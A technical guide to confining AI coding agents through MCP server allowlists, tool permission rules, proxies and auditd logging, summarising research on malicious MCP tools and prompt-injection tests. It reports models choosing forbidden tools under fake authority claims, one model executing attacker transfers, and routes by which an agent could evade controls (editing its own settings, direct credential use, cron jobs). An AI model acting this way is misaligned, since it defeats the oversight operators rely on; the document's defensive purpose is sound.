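An MCP allowlist limits which MCP servers the harness may load, before agent hooks check individual tool calls. An organisation that wants its agents to use a ticket system through MCP has to decide whether the harness may load the ticket server, which of the server's tools the model may see and call, and which arguments are acceptable, such as the projects a search may cover. The server allowlists in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot control only whether a server loads. Restrictions on tools and arguments have to go into permission rules, agent hooks or a proxy.

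### What it means to admit a local server

A local MCP server runs under the user's account, and Anthropic recommends this type for tools that need direct access to the system. The harness sends the server requests that name a tool and its arguments, but these requests don't limit what the server's code can do. A server that offers only a weather lookup can also read the user's SSH keys, even at startup, before the model has called any tool. An allowlist controls whether the server starts. Once it is running, only the operating system can confine it, for example with Linux's kernel security modules.

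The organisation also has to judge the code, because Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not security-audit any MCP server. A server's descriptions of its tools are poor evidence that the tools are safe. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) showed this in *ToolGuardian* by making malicious versions of eight tools from open-source MCP servers. Each version kept the original description and still did the advertised job. Their system collects evidence from a tool's description, system calls, source code and effects in a trial run, then applies fixed rules to decide whether to admit the tool.

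Without the source code, the rules classified 88% of the 16 tools correctly, which is consistent with admitting two malicious tools and refusing no harmless ones. With the source code, the system detected more risky behaviour but also refused more harmless tools with powerful functions. The sample is small, but it suggests that even a careful review before approval can miss a malicious tool. Most administrators have less evidence than this when they add a server to an allowlist.

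### A fixed set of servers in Claude Code

The strictest control in Claude Code, short of turning MCP off, is a file called `managed-mcp.json`. On Linux it belongs in `/etc/claude-code`, next to the managed settings. This example defines one remote and one local server:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "docs": { "type": "http", "url": "https://mcp.example.com/docs/mcp" },
    "tickets": { "command": "/opt/mcp/tickets", "args": ["--read-only"] }
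  }
}
```

With this file in place, users cannot add or change MCP servers, and Claude Code ignores any that come with plugins. If a user names another server on the command line, Claude Code on a workstation exits with an error. Claude Code also leaves out the connectors it would normally fetch from the user's claude.ai account, unless the administrator permits them with a separate setting. An empty `mcpServers` object turns MCP off, except for anything the administrator has allowed elsewhere. The file does not affect connectors that Claude's desktop app passes to its own sessions. The organisation controls those in its claude.ai settings.

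Anthropic's servers cannot deliver this file, so the organisation needs another way to install it on each machine. Every user of the machine can read the file, so it is a bad place for passwords or API keys. To confirm that the file works, an administrator can run `claude mcp list`, which should show only the approved servers, and then try to add a server with an invented address. Claude Code should reject the command without contacting the address.

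A less restrictive option is the `managedMcpServers` setting, which gives every user a set of remote servers and lets them keep their own servers. It accepts only `https` addresses and rejects any entry that contains a command, so it cannot start a program on the user's computer. Users can turn off these servers for themselves but cannot edit them.

A fixed set of MCP servers suits an organisation that already knows which ones its developers need. At Elastic, most of the 300-odd servers had one or two users, so a fixed set would have interrupted many small projects on the first day. Claude Code can also filter the servers that users add themselves.

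### Filtering servers by address, command or name

The `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers` settings filter servers that are already configured. An allowlist entry permits a server but does not install it. Each entry identifies servers by address, start command or name.

A `serverUrl` entry may contain `*` as a wildcard. Matching ignores case in the hostname but not in the path. An entry with a full hostname and no port covers only the standard port, which is 443 for `https`. This default is sensible for an allowlist, but in a denylist it is easy to miss that `https://staging.example.com/*` leaves every other port on that host unblocked. `*://staging.example.com:*/*` blocks the host on all ports and over any scheme.

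A `serverCommand` entry must match the server's command and arguments exactly and in order. Claude Code does not compare the environment variables in the server's configuration, although some of them change what a program loads at startup. Anthropic advises administrators who want to fix those values to define the server in `managed-mcp.json`. An exact command match also does not guarantee that the same code runs each time. If the command is `npx` with a package name, it can fetch a different release later unless the entry includes a version number. If the command is the path of a script, the agent's account must not have write access to that script.

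A `serverName` entry matches the label that the user gave the server.

Before Claude Code loads a server, it works through these steps:

1. It merges the allowlist entries from all settings levels into one allowlist, and the denylist entries into one denylist.
2. It blocks the server if any denylist entry matches. No other setting can override this.
3. It looks for a match in the allowlist. If no settings level defines an allowlist, every server that passed step 2 loads.

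Step 3 depends on the type of server. If the allowlist contains any URL entries, every remote server must match one of them, and if it contains any command entries, every local server must match one of those. Name entries count only for a server type that has no URL or command entries. Claude Code repeats the checks whenever a user reconnects a server or turns a disabled one back on.

### An example policy

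The following managed settings permit remote servers on one host, apart from its administration tools, and one local program:

```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.example.com/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["/opt/mcp/tickets", "--read-only"] }
  ],
  "deniedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.example.com/admin/*" }
  ]
}
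```

Suppose that a user has configured four servers:

| Name | Address or command | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docs` | `https://mcp.example.com/docs/mcp` | Loads | No denylist entry matches, and the address fits the allowed pattern |
| `admin` | `https://mcp.example.com/admin/mcp` | Blocked | The denylist entry matches, so the allowed pattern no longer counts |
| `tickets` | `/opt/mcp/tickets --read-only --verbose` | Blocked | The extra argument means that the command is not an exact match |
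| `docs-local` | `npx -y some-docs-server` | Blocked | The list contains a command entry, and this command does not match it |

The ticket server would load without `--verbose`. Exact matching is a nuisance here, but it also prevents a user or agent from dropping `--read-only`. The rule that denies `admin` depends on the server's path, so if the host offers only a few services, listing each permitted address is safer than allowing the whole host with an exception.

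Anthropic warns that a name entry is not a security control, and the fourth server shows why. If the administrator had replaced the command entry with `{ "serverName": "docs-local" }`, the allowlist would contain no command entries, and any local program the user named `docs-local` would load. Names are more useful in a denylist, where they can block a claude.ai connector by its display name, but the block stops working if the name changes.

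This policy needs `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`. Without it, the merge in step 1 includes the user's own allowlist, so anyone who can edit `~/.claude/settings.json`, usually including the agent, can approve more servers. With it, Claude Code ignores allowlists from user and project settings but still applies their denylists, since those can only block more. From version 2.1.273, Claude Code applies this setting from any administrator-controlled source, so setting it in a file on the machine still works when the organisation also uses settings from Anthropic's servers that do not mention MCP. The similarly named `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` locks permission rules and has no effect on the MCP allowlist.

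Some servers skip the allowlist:

- the organisation's own servers, from `managedMcpServers` or `managed-mcp.json`, although Claude Code still checks a server from the file if its command, arguments, address or headers contain an environment variable;
- built-in servers, such as the ones that connect Claude Code to the Chrome browser or to a code editor;
- the Slack tools that Claude uses in sessions started from Slack.

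The denylist still applies to all of these. Neither list applies to servers that run inside the application that started the session. The exemptions have changed between versions, so an administrator should recheck them after an update.

A blocked server can disappear without any message to the user, so Anthropic advises administrators to tell affected users before a new restriction takes effect. Administrators can find out which servers people use by exporting Claude Code's usage data with `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`, which adds the names of MCP servers and tools.

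### Copilot and Cline

In August 2026, GitHub introduced allowlists for Copilot with the same two setting names and the same three kinds of entry. An enterprise owner puts them in `copilot/managed-settings.json` in a designated repository called `.github-private`, and Copilot's clients apply them. GitHub also describes name entries as a convenience, not a security control.

Claude Code merges allowlists from different levels unless the administrator sets the lock, whereas Copilot requires a server to pass every layer of policy, so another layer can only restrict the choice further. The exception is a setting that the enterprise owner marks as overridable, which lets a team define its own lists on top of the baseline. Copilot also blocks servers when the configuration is malformed or when it cannot verify the configuration. This is safer than allowing them, but a typing error could cut off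 every developer's servers at once.

At launch, the lists applied to the Copilot app, the Copilot command-line program and VS Code. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, administrators must deliver the lists to VS Code through managed settings, not through a developer's own editor settings or `mcp.json`. Organisations that use Copilot in other editors have to test whether the lists work there.

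GitHub's older method restricts Copilot to servers in a registry that the organisation hosts. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* rates this method as weaker because it matches only server names or identifiers, and users can bypass it by editing configuration files. GitHub still labels the method a public preview and is not prioritising its development.

Cline, another coding agent, also matches local servers by the name in the user's configuration. It treats an empty allowlist as no restriction, whereas an empty allowlist in Claude Code permits only the exempt servers.

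### Choosing tools and arguments

A server that passes the allowlist usually brings all its tools with it. A mail server may offer both a search and a function that deletes every message. To limit them in Claude Code, an administrator can write permission rules with the tools' full names, which start with `mcp__` and continue with the server's name and the tool's own:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
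    "allow": ["mcp__tickets__search"],
    "deny": ["mcp__tickets__delete"]
  }
}
```

Under these rules, Claude Code runs the search without a prompt and refuses the deletion, but it normally asks the user before running any other tool on the ticket server. The rules are therefore not an allowlist, because a hurried user can approve a tool that the server adds later. An allowlist needs an agent hook that matches all of the server's tools and denies every name except the approved ones.

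Tool rules also depend on the server's name. If a user has added the ticket server under a different name, a rule for `mcp__tickets__delete` does not match its tools. Tool rules are therefore most reliable for servers in `managed-mcp.json`, where the administrator chooses the names.

An agent hook can also check a tool call's arguments, for example by comparing the project in a ticket search with a short list of allowed projects. These checks work best on arguments with a few clear values, such as a project, a recipient or an amount. They do little for a tool that accepts free text, a database query or a shell command.

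### Tools that change after approval

An administrator approves a tool as it is at the time of review. MCP lets a server change its list of tools later, and the harness passes the new descriptions to the model. A tool that only read data during the review may later modify it or have a new argument for personal details. The allowlist and permission rules still match because the server's address and the tool's name stay the same.

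An administrator can pin the version of a local server and install it where the agent's account cannot alter it, but the operator of a remote server can change its code at any time. A proxy could store a hash of each approved tool definition and withhold the tool if the definition changes. This would detect changes to a tool's description or arguments, but not changes to its behaviour that leave the definition the same.

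Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes an extension to MCP that would at least confirm who runs a server. His company, Enclawed, has built it into its own agent software. The server publishes a small signed document at a fixed address on its site, giving its identity and the sensitivity level of the data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the harness fetches the document and checks that:

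- the signing key is on a list stored on the harness's side, has not expired and may vouch for that level;
- the signature is valid;
- the level is high enough for the data involved;
- the document came from one of the hosts it names, if it names any.

The harness then checks every call against a list of permitted tools for that server and refuses calls to unlisted tools before any data leaves the computer. It records each decision in a log whose entries are linked by hashes, so that later changes can be detected. Enclawed's strict edition blocks a server that fails the check, while the open edition issues a warning and leaves the decision to the software that hosts the agent.

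Metere had a language model invent variations on permitted tool names and forge signed documents. The software rejected all 27,025 distinct names and all 14,378 forgeries. This mainly confirms that the code works, since a program that compares names exactly and verifies digital signatures should reject them. His smaller set of designed attacks was more revealing because it exposed a fault in an earlier version, which had not properly tied a document to the host that presented it.

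The proposal checks a server when it is admitted but does not address tools that change afterwards. Metere leaves those changes to a separate monitor, which could store its tool definitions under the server's verified identity. Public servers also do not yet publish the documents the proposal calls for. Enclawed uses its own signed configuration to connect to Google's Gmail server, so for now the closed list of tools provides most of the protection there.

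### Hiding a tool and forbidding it

A developer can put the allowlist in the prompt and tell the model to use nothing else, without enforcing it. Uppala (2026) measured how well this works in *Prompts Don't Protect*, published in May. He collected 507 tool definitions modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and grouped them by area, such as payments or analytics. He then wrote 200 tasks that tried to get an agent from one area to use a tool from another. Some tasks named the forbidden operation, some implied it, some included a claim of special authority, and some began with a harmless request. In one task, an analytics agent received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, demanding an urgent refund of $5,000.

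Each of three models attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, the model received between 71 and 182 tools from both areas and no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools and a prompt that listed the permitted ones and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

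| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Filtering proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The prompt helped two of the models a great deal and Qwen very little. Claims of authority worked best on Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the list. The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because a model cannot choose a tool that is not on the list it chooses from.

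The other percentages probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because Uppala required the models to call a tool in every task instead of letting them refuse or ask a question. In a separate test, he lifted this requirement and gave the models 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the list in the prompt, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, while the small open models Qwen and Llama made none in 35% and 13%. With the proxy, the figures were 99% for Haiku, 86% for Qwen and 29% for Llama.

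All three models were small or already dated in 2026, and Uppala tried only one form of prompt, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a current agent would behave. But the models differed in how well they obeyed a list in a prompt, so obedience has to be measured for each one. The proxy's effect on useful work also varied by model. Across 140 permitted requests, it never refused a legitimate call, but Qwen picked the correct tool less often with the proxy than with the prompt (48.6% against 60.7%), while Llama picked it slightly more often.

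The proxy itself took 1.5 milliseconds for a typical request, mostly on a database query, and 4.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Uppala measured this on one machine, without network delays or many simultaneous users. Even a delay several times longer would be hard to notice beside a model's response time.

The harness sends the model a name, a description and a list of arguments for each tool. If a tool is listed but forbidden, the model has to weigh a written prohibition against a request that the tool would satisfy perfectly. Hiding the tool by leaving out its definition avoids this conflict and keeps the context shorter. Uppala estimates that a written allowlist for 500 tools would take about 25,000 tokens in every request.

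A model can still produce the name of a tool hidden from it, for example because injected text mentioned it. Uppala's proxy therefore checks permissions again when a call arrives. This second check enforces the policy, and hiding the tools reduces how often the proxy has to refuse a call. An agent with a shell and a credential for the payment service may still be able to reach the service without the MCP tool.

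### Checks in the client, a proxy or the kernel

A check in the client is the easiest to install because the harness already includes it, but each harness needs its own configuration. A proxy can apply one policy to all harnesses, provided they cannot bypass it.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a proxy that checks an agent's tool calls against a signed file called a "mandate". The person or organisation responsible for the agent signs the mandate, which lists the permitted tools, limits on their arguments, an expiry date and any quotas. A mandate could, for example, permit refunds up to €100 each and €1,000 a week, and require a person to confirm each one. The proxy permits a call, holds it for confirmation or refuses it, without using a language model to decide. It refuses anything the mandate does not mention. A mandate can limit arguments only with simple conditions, such as an exact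 value, a set of values or a numeric range, so a reviewer can explain each decision in a line or two.

To keep agents from bypassing the proxy, Racioppi has the servers behind it accept connections only from the proxy, which proves its identity with a certificate. An organisation can do this for servers it runs itself. An agent can still connect directly to a public service that accepts a developer's own token, unless the organisation keeps the token in the proxy, out of the agent's reach. The harness could also start its own copy of a local server, so the server must run, and its credentials must be stored, under an account that the agent cannot use.

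Mandato was still under construction when Racioppi described it, and he reports no measurements. He aims to keep the added delay within 5% of a typical tool's running time for 95% of calls that need no confirmation. He acknowledges that a call can satisfy every condition and still be a bad idea.

In the kernel of Son's experimental operating system, a gateway checks the format of each call, whether the agent has the trust level the tool requires, how often the agent has called the tool, and whether the arguments contain known attack phrases. A language model then judges whether the call is dangerous, but fixed rules determine the final decision. If the model is unavailable, the gateway refuses all calls.

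Son tested this on 101 tool calls that he had labelled himself. The gateway stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it stopped only 10 of the dangerous calls, and its F1 score, which combines missed dangers and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.789 to 0.357. The fixed checks took 11.3 microseconds, but the model took about 358 milliseconds, which limits the whole system to roughly three calls a second.

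Son's gateway works because agents in his system run in a sandbox that they can reach out of only through the kernel. An ordinary Linux kernel handles MCP traffic only as data on pipes and network connections, so it can't allow or refuse individual tools. On a developer's Linux machine, the practical places to enforce an allowlist are therefore the client and a proxy, with kernel rules to limit what local servers can do. A sensible division is to let the client control which servers load and to use a proxy for the few that handle money, customer data or production systems.

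### What an allowlist leaves undecided

Even a perfect allowlist controls only which servers and tools an agent can use, not which data a permitted tool receives. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) examines this problem with a benchmark of 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks. The benchmark tests eight conditions that should hold for every call, including that a tool's description can never grant permission and that a user's click on "approve" cannot replace a missing permission. A script makes the harmful requests, so the results do not depend on whether a model can be tricked into making them.

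All 18 attacks succeeded when the server was connected with no further checks. An agent whose only control is a server allowlist is about as exposed to the servers on that list. Checks on descriptions, ownership and identity stopped 7 attacks when the simulated user approved every prompt. When the user declined every high-risk prompt, 3 attacks still succeeded and only 14 of the 25 legitimate tasks finished.

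Liu then tested two controllers that compare each call with a grant, a record of who may use which tool on which file or destination. Both stopped all the attacks and completed all the tasks. Since he built the controllers and the attacks around the same eight conditions, the perfect scores don't show how well the controllers would handle new attacks.

His tests with real MCP servers, including Microsoft's Playwright browser server, are more informative. They compare the grants with two stricter methods, session budgets and handles. A session budget blocks the agent from writing or sending anything outside once it has read something sensitive. A handle gives the agent a reference to the sensitive data instead of the text, and the agent can pass that reference only to destinations cleared for it.

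| Action | No control | Grant for each call | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file without a grant | Happens | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy a secret to a permitted web address | Happens | Happens | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Works | Works | Refused | Works |
| Send a secret that the agent already has as text | Happens | Happens | Blocked | Happens |
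| Copy a secret that has no label or a wrong one to a file | Happens | Happens | Happens | Happens |

The grants are stricter than any allowlist in Claude Code or Copilot because they cover the destination as well as the tool. They did not stop the agent from copying a secret to an address it was allowed to use. The session budget prevented that, but it also blocked a harmless note. Handles avoided this problem as long as the agent had not already obtained the secret some other way. All the methods depended on someone having labelled the secret correctly.

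Liu also ran language models on simulated office and banking tasks that contained injected instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never attempted the attacker's goal, although the injected text reached it in 141 of 144 sessions. When nothing restrained it, DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out four attacks, including a transfer to the attacker. In the runs with a controller, it made ten calls toward the attacker's goal, and the controllers blocked all of them.

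The controllers also reduced success on ordinary tasks. In a follow-up with three other models, tasks without an attack succeeded in 68 of 69 sessions without a controller, compared with 60 of 68 and 59 of 67 with one. Liu had derived the grants from a single correct solution to each task, so the controllers refused calls in which a model chose a different date, title or recipient. Most of the refused calls differed from that solution in substance, so looser matching of formats would not have let them through. A real administrator would have no such solution to work from and would have to guess more. Tight rules on arguments are therefore easiest to justify for a few actions with serious consequences, such as payments, deletions and messages to people outside the organisation.

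## Recording the agent's processes with auditd

Agent hooks and MCP allowlists operate on tool calls, so neither records the programs that a command such as `npm test` starts. The Linux audit system and its service, auditd, can record them but can't block actions.

### From a system call to the log

An event passes through five steps:

1. A process makes a system call, for example `execve` to start a program.
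2. The kernel carries out the call, or refuses it under the ordinary permissions.
3. As the call ends, the kernel compares it with the audit rules from top to bottom. The first matching rule decides whether the kernel creates an event.
4. The kernel writes the event as one or more records and puts them in a queue in memory.
5. auditd reads the queue and appends the records to `/var/log/audit/audit.log`. It can also pass them to plugins, such as one that copies them to another machine.

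By step 3 the call has already succeeded or failed, so no audit rule can stop it. Each rule contains `always` or `never`, which determines only whether the kernel creates an event, not whether it allows the call.

On many systems, new audit rules have no effect at first. According to Ubuntu's manual page *auditctl(8)*, the default configuration often includes the rule `-a never,task`, which makes every new process skip all other audit rules to avoid a small slowdown. To use auditd, an administrator has to delete `10-no-audit.rules` from the audit rules directory and add `10-base-config.rules`. Restarting the computer afterwards is safest, because processes that started under the old rule continue to skip the new ones. `auditctl -l` lists the active rules, and `auditctl -s` shows auditd's process ID, or 0 if it is not running.

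### Picking out the agent

Audit rules match properties of a process, such as its account. The examples below assume that the agent runs under its own account, called `agent`. A rule can match either `uid`, the account the process runs under now, or `auid`, the login identifier, which is the account the user originally logged in with. Child processes inherit the `auid`, and it stays the same when someone uses `sudo` to act as another user.

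The way the agent starts determines which field is useful:

| How the agent starts | `uid` | `auid` | Useful filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the developer's own session | Developer | Developer | None that separates it from the developer's other programs |
| With `sudo -u agent` | `agent` | Developer | `uid=agent` |
| After an SSH login as `agent` | `agent` | `agent` | `auid=agent` |
| As a system service set to run as `agent` | `agent` | Usually unset | `uid=agent` |
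| In a container started by a system service | Depends on the container | Usually unset | The `uid` as the host numbers it |

Logging in as `agent` works best because the login user ID (`auid`) stays `agent` even if a program in the agent's process tree switches to root. A `uid` filter would stop matching that program because its `uid` changes. Local MCP servers also inherit the `auid` from the harness.

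A service has no login, so its `auid` is normally unset. *audit.rules(7)* (Grubb, 2023) gives the unset value as -1, which appears in logs as 4294967295, and selects ordinary users with `-F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset`. If every rule includes this filter, auditd will record nothing from an agent that runs as a service. An administrator can instead filter on `uid`, or configure the service to open a login session, which can set the `auid`.

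In a container, the `auid` depends on what started the container. Container software that runs as a system service passes on its own unset value, while software that a developer starts directly passes on the developer's `auid`. A container may also map its accounts to different account numbers on the host. With the option `--loginuid-immutable`, the kernel makes the `auid` permanent once it is set. Ubuntu warns that this option causes problems in certain kinds of containers, so an administrator should try it on a test machine first.

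A third filter, `exe`, matches the path of the program that a process is running. It works for the harness but not for the shells, package managers and tests beneath it, because each has its own path. The kernel checks the filter after the new program has replaced the old one, so a rule for `execve` with the harness's path records the start of the harness but misses the start of the shell. If the harness runs on Node.js, its path is that of `node`, and the rule also matches every other Node.js program on the machine.

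The kernel has no filter for a process and all its descendants. In 2012, a developer proposed one called `exe_children`, and Grubb (2012), in *Support for auditing on the actions of a not-yet-executed process*, suggested also using the proposed filters to detect files that `scp` copies out of a directory. The kernel later gained the filter for a single executable, but Moore (2015), in *add audit by children of executable path*, was not convinced that it needed the one for descendants and did not apply the patch. The field is still missing from Ubuntu's manual. It would be useful for auditing an agent that starts dozens of short-lived programs.

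A rule that uses the `exe` filter keeps working when an update replaces the program file, but the kernel deletes the rule if someone moves or removes the directory containing that file, according to the description of the change in the Linux kernel's *audit* code. A harness that installs each version in a new directory can lose its rule this way.

Filtering by account sometimes finds processes outside the agent's process tree. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a job with cron, the Linux service that runs programs at set times. The job later starts as a child of cron, not of the agent. If the job belongs to the account `agent`, cron normally starts it with that account's `uid` and `auid`, so the rules still match. The rules do not match a job that runs as root, or work that the agent asks another service to do.

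### A small set of rules

The following file records program starts, changes to a few sensitive files, and outgoing connections. Its name could be `/etc/audit/rules.d/50-agent.rules`.

```
# Programs that the agent starts
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F auid=agent -F key=agent-exec

# Changes to managed settings, hook programs and user settings
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/etc/claude-code -F perm=wa -F key=agent-config
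-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/usr/local/lib/agent-policy -F perm=wa -F key=agent-config
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F path=/home/agent/.claude/settings.json -F perm=wa -F key=agent-config

# Changes to credentials
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/home/agent/.ssh -F perm=wa -F key=agent-cred

# Outgoing connections over IPv4 and IPv6
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S connect -F saddr_fam=2 -F auid=agent -F key=agent-net
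-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S connect -F saddr_fam=10 -F auid=agent -F key=agent-net
```

In each rule, `exit` is the list that the kernel checks when a system call ends, `-S` specifies the system calls, and each `-F` adds a condition. A rule matches only if all its conditions hold, so IPv4 and IPv6 need separate rules. The `key` is a label of up to 31 bytes that appears in the event and can be used to search for it. `augenrules --load` combines the files in the rules directory and loads the result.

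The rule for program starts also records failed attempts, because it has no condition on the result. Adding `-F success=1` would shorten the log but leave out attempts to run programs that were missing or forbidden.

**File changes.** The permissions `w` and `a` stand for writing and changing attributes, such as the owner. These rules have no `auid` condition, so they record changes by anyone, including administrators. They can also record refused attempts. If the kernel denies the agent's attempt to edit the managed settings, the event contains `success=no` and is probably more interesting than most successful writes.

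A `dir` rule covers everything below the directory except other file systems mounted there. A `path` rule covers one file and accepts no wildcards. The example uses `path` for `settings.json` because Claude Code also keeps session files in `.claude`, and a rule for the whole directory would record all of them. Adding `r` to the permissions records files opened for reading. This can be worthwhile for SSH keys, but Elastic's experience with `.env` files suggests that reads of project credentials will mostly be routine.

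The connection rules record the remote address and port but not the hostname or the data. Filtering on `success=1` would miss connections from the many programs, including Node.js, that don't wait for a connection to complete, because the kernel at first reports their calls as unsuccessful. The rules also miss traffic sent without calling `connect`, which some network protocols allow.

The value `b64` limits a rule to 64-bit system calls. The 32-bit calls can have different numbers, so on a machine that can run 32-bit programs each rule needs a second copy with `arch=b32`. Programs can also submit operations through io_uring, a Linux interface that passes requests to the kernel in batches. The rules above do not cover these operations. The kernel checks them against a separate list, for which *audit.rules(7)* gives this example:

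```
-a always,io_uring -S openat,openat2 -F key=access
```

System-call rules slow down every program on the machine, because the kernel evaluates them each time any program makes a system call. Combining several calls in one rule, as in the first rule above, reduces the slowdown. File rules add less overhead because the kernel checks them only for calls that involve files. Many older guides use the short form `-w /etc/claude-code -p wa`, which Ubuntu marks as deprecated because it performs poorly.

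### Reading one event

Suppose that the harness runs `npm test` and starts a shell for it. The first rule would produce an event like this one, which is illustrative and leaves out some fields:

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791210331.412:48213): arch=c000003e syscall=59
  success=yes exit=0 items=2 ppid=4120 pid=4177 auid=1500 uid=1500
  ses=12 comm="bash" exe="/usr/bin/bash" key="agent-exec"
type=EXECVE msg=audit(1791210331.412:48213): argc=3 a0="/bin/bash"
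  a1="-c" a2=6E706D2074657374
type=CWD msg=audit(1791210331.412:48213): cwd="/home/agent/shop"
type=PATH msg=audit(1791210331.412:48213): item=0 name="/bin/bash"
  mode=0100755 ouid=0
type=PATH msg=audit(1791210331.412:48213): item=1
  name="/lib64/ld-linux-x86-64.so.2" mode=0100755 ouid=0
type=PROCTITLE msg=audit(1791210331.412:48213):
  proctitle=2F62696E2F62617368002D63006E706D2074657374
```

All six records have the same identifier, made up of the time in seconds since 1970 and a serial number.

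- **SYSCALL** describes the call. On this processor type, number 59 is `execve`. The shell is process 4177, its parent is process 4120 (the harness), and account 1500 is `agent`.
- **EXECVE** lists the arguments. The third is in hexadecimal because it contains a space. Decoded, it is `npm test`.
- **CWD** is the working directory, which helps to interpret relative paths in the other records.
- **PATH** gives a file that the call used. A program start usually has two such records, one for the program and one for the loader that prepares it to run.
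- **PROCTITLE** repeats the command line in hexadecimal, sometimes shortened.

A text search for `npm test` in the raw log would miss this event. The program `ausearch` can find it by its key, and the option `-i` translates numbers and hexadecimal text:

```
ausearch --start today -k agent-exec -i
ausearch --start today -a 48213 -i
ausearch --start today --ppid 4177 -i
```

The first command lists all of today's program starts, the second shows this one event, and the third shows events from direct children of the shell. An investigator can rebuild the process tree by repeating the third command with each new process number. The tree may have gaps because these rules do not record when a process copies itself without starting a new program. For an overview, `aureport --start this-week --key --summary` counts the events for each key.

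Ubuntu's *auditd.conf(5)* warns that auditd can mix records from different events and does not guarantee their order, so a custom parser should group records by identifier.

Like a decision log, EXECVE records can contain passwords and access tokens. Audit rules can't exclude commands that contain a secret, because the kernel receives text arguments as memory addresses and the rules can't compare the text stored there. A filter that removes secrets later has to decode the hexadecimal values first, or it will miss any argument that contains a space. An administrator can drop EXECVE and PROCTITLE records with an exclude rule, but the log will then lack the arguments passed to each program. It is better to give the agent its credentials through files or environment variables, which these records do not include, and to restrict who can read the log. By default, the log belongs to the group `root`.

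### Full queues, full disks and locked rules

The kernel's queue holds 64 records by default, which a busy build can fill very quickly. When the queue is full, the kernel makes the program that caused the event wait for space, by default for up to 60 seconds. If there is still no space, the kernel loses the record and acts on its failure setting. A control section for a developer's machine could look like this:

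```
-b 8192
-f 1
--loginuid-immutable
-e 2
```

The first line enlarges the queue. The second sets how the kernel responds to a serious error, such as a full queue or a lack of kernel memory. With `0` the kernel does nothing, with `1` it writes a message to the kernel log, and with `2` it halts the machine in a panic. Ubuntu expects secure environments to choose `2`, which makes recording fail closed. On a developer's computer, however, a large test run could then crash the machine and destroy unsaved work. `1` seems the better choice there, together with an alert when the `lost` counter in `auditctl -s` rises.

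The last line locks the audit configuration until the next restart. The kernel rejects later changes, even from root, and records each attempt. The line has to come last because any rule after it would fail to load. The lock also prevents legitimate repairs, so if the kernel has deleted an `exe` rule because its directory moved, only a restart can restore it. The lock does not protect the log or the rules file from an agent with root access.

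Disk space needs its own settings, in `/etc/audit/auditd.conf`:

```
max_log_file = 50
num_logs = 10
max_log_file_action = rotate
space_left = 10%
space_left_action = email
admin_space_left = 5%
admin_space_left_action = syslog
disk_full_action = syslog
```

With these values, auditd starts a new log file every 50 MiB and keeps the ten most recent. It sends an email when free disk space falls to 10%, and writes further warnings at 5% and when the disk is full. At that point auditd stops recording, but the machine remains usable.

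With the `suspend` action, auditd stops writing but keeps running, so a check that only looks for the process won't detect the problem. Where the law or a contract requires a complete log, Ubuntu suggests a separate partition for it, `keep_logs` instead of `rotate`, and `single` or `halt` when the disk is full. `single` restricts the machine to its console, and `halt` shuts it down. With this setup, someone has to move old files to an archive before the partition fills up.

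### Estimating the daily volume

The volume per day is events per second times bytes per event times seconds of activity. The table below assumes that the agent works for eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, a day. The event rates and the event size in the first row are invented for illustration. The other rows use 850 bytes per event, an average that *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) reports for auditd on a file-system test.

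| What the rules record | Events per second | Bytes per event | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program starts and connections | 5 | 1,500 | 216 MB |
| Every file the agent opens | 300 | 850 | 7.3 GB |
| Nearly every file, process and network call | 5,000 | 850 | 122 GB |

At 216 MB a day, the ten 50 MiB files configured above would hold a little over two days of records. That is too short for most investigations, so the administrator would have to increase `num_logs` or copy the records elsewhere.

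The choice of system calls matters far more than any other setting. Reads and writes account for much of the difference between the rows. An audit file rule with `perm=r` or `perm=w` checks how a program opens a file and ignores each later read or write, because recording those would overwhelm the log.

A trial on a real machine gives better inputs than any estimate. After a normal working day, this command prints the number of bytes that one key has produced:

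```
ausearch --start today -k agent-exec --raw | wc -c
```

If one harmless program causes most of the events, a `never` rule above the others can exclude those events. Such exceptions should be rare, since they also hide any harmful use of the same program.

### Measured costs and losses

Sekar and his co-authors tested auditd under a much heavier load than the rules above would produce. They recorded 80 different system calls from all processes, including every read and write, on an Ubuntu 22.04 machine with two processor cores. One test program imitated the file operations of a mail server, and the other started `/bin/echo` repeatedly. auditd lost no events, but the mail-server test took about eight times as long as normal and the `/bin/echo` test about five times as long. A three-minute run of the mail-server test produced 26 GB of records.

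They also stopped each test at a random moment and found that, on average, about 79,000 records had not yet reached the disk in the mail-server test and 88,000 in the other. An attacker who gains root access can erase records still in memory by stopping the audit software. The log may therefore be missing the last and most important part of an attack, even if auditd forwards everything it writes.

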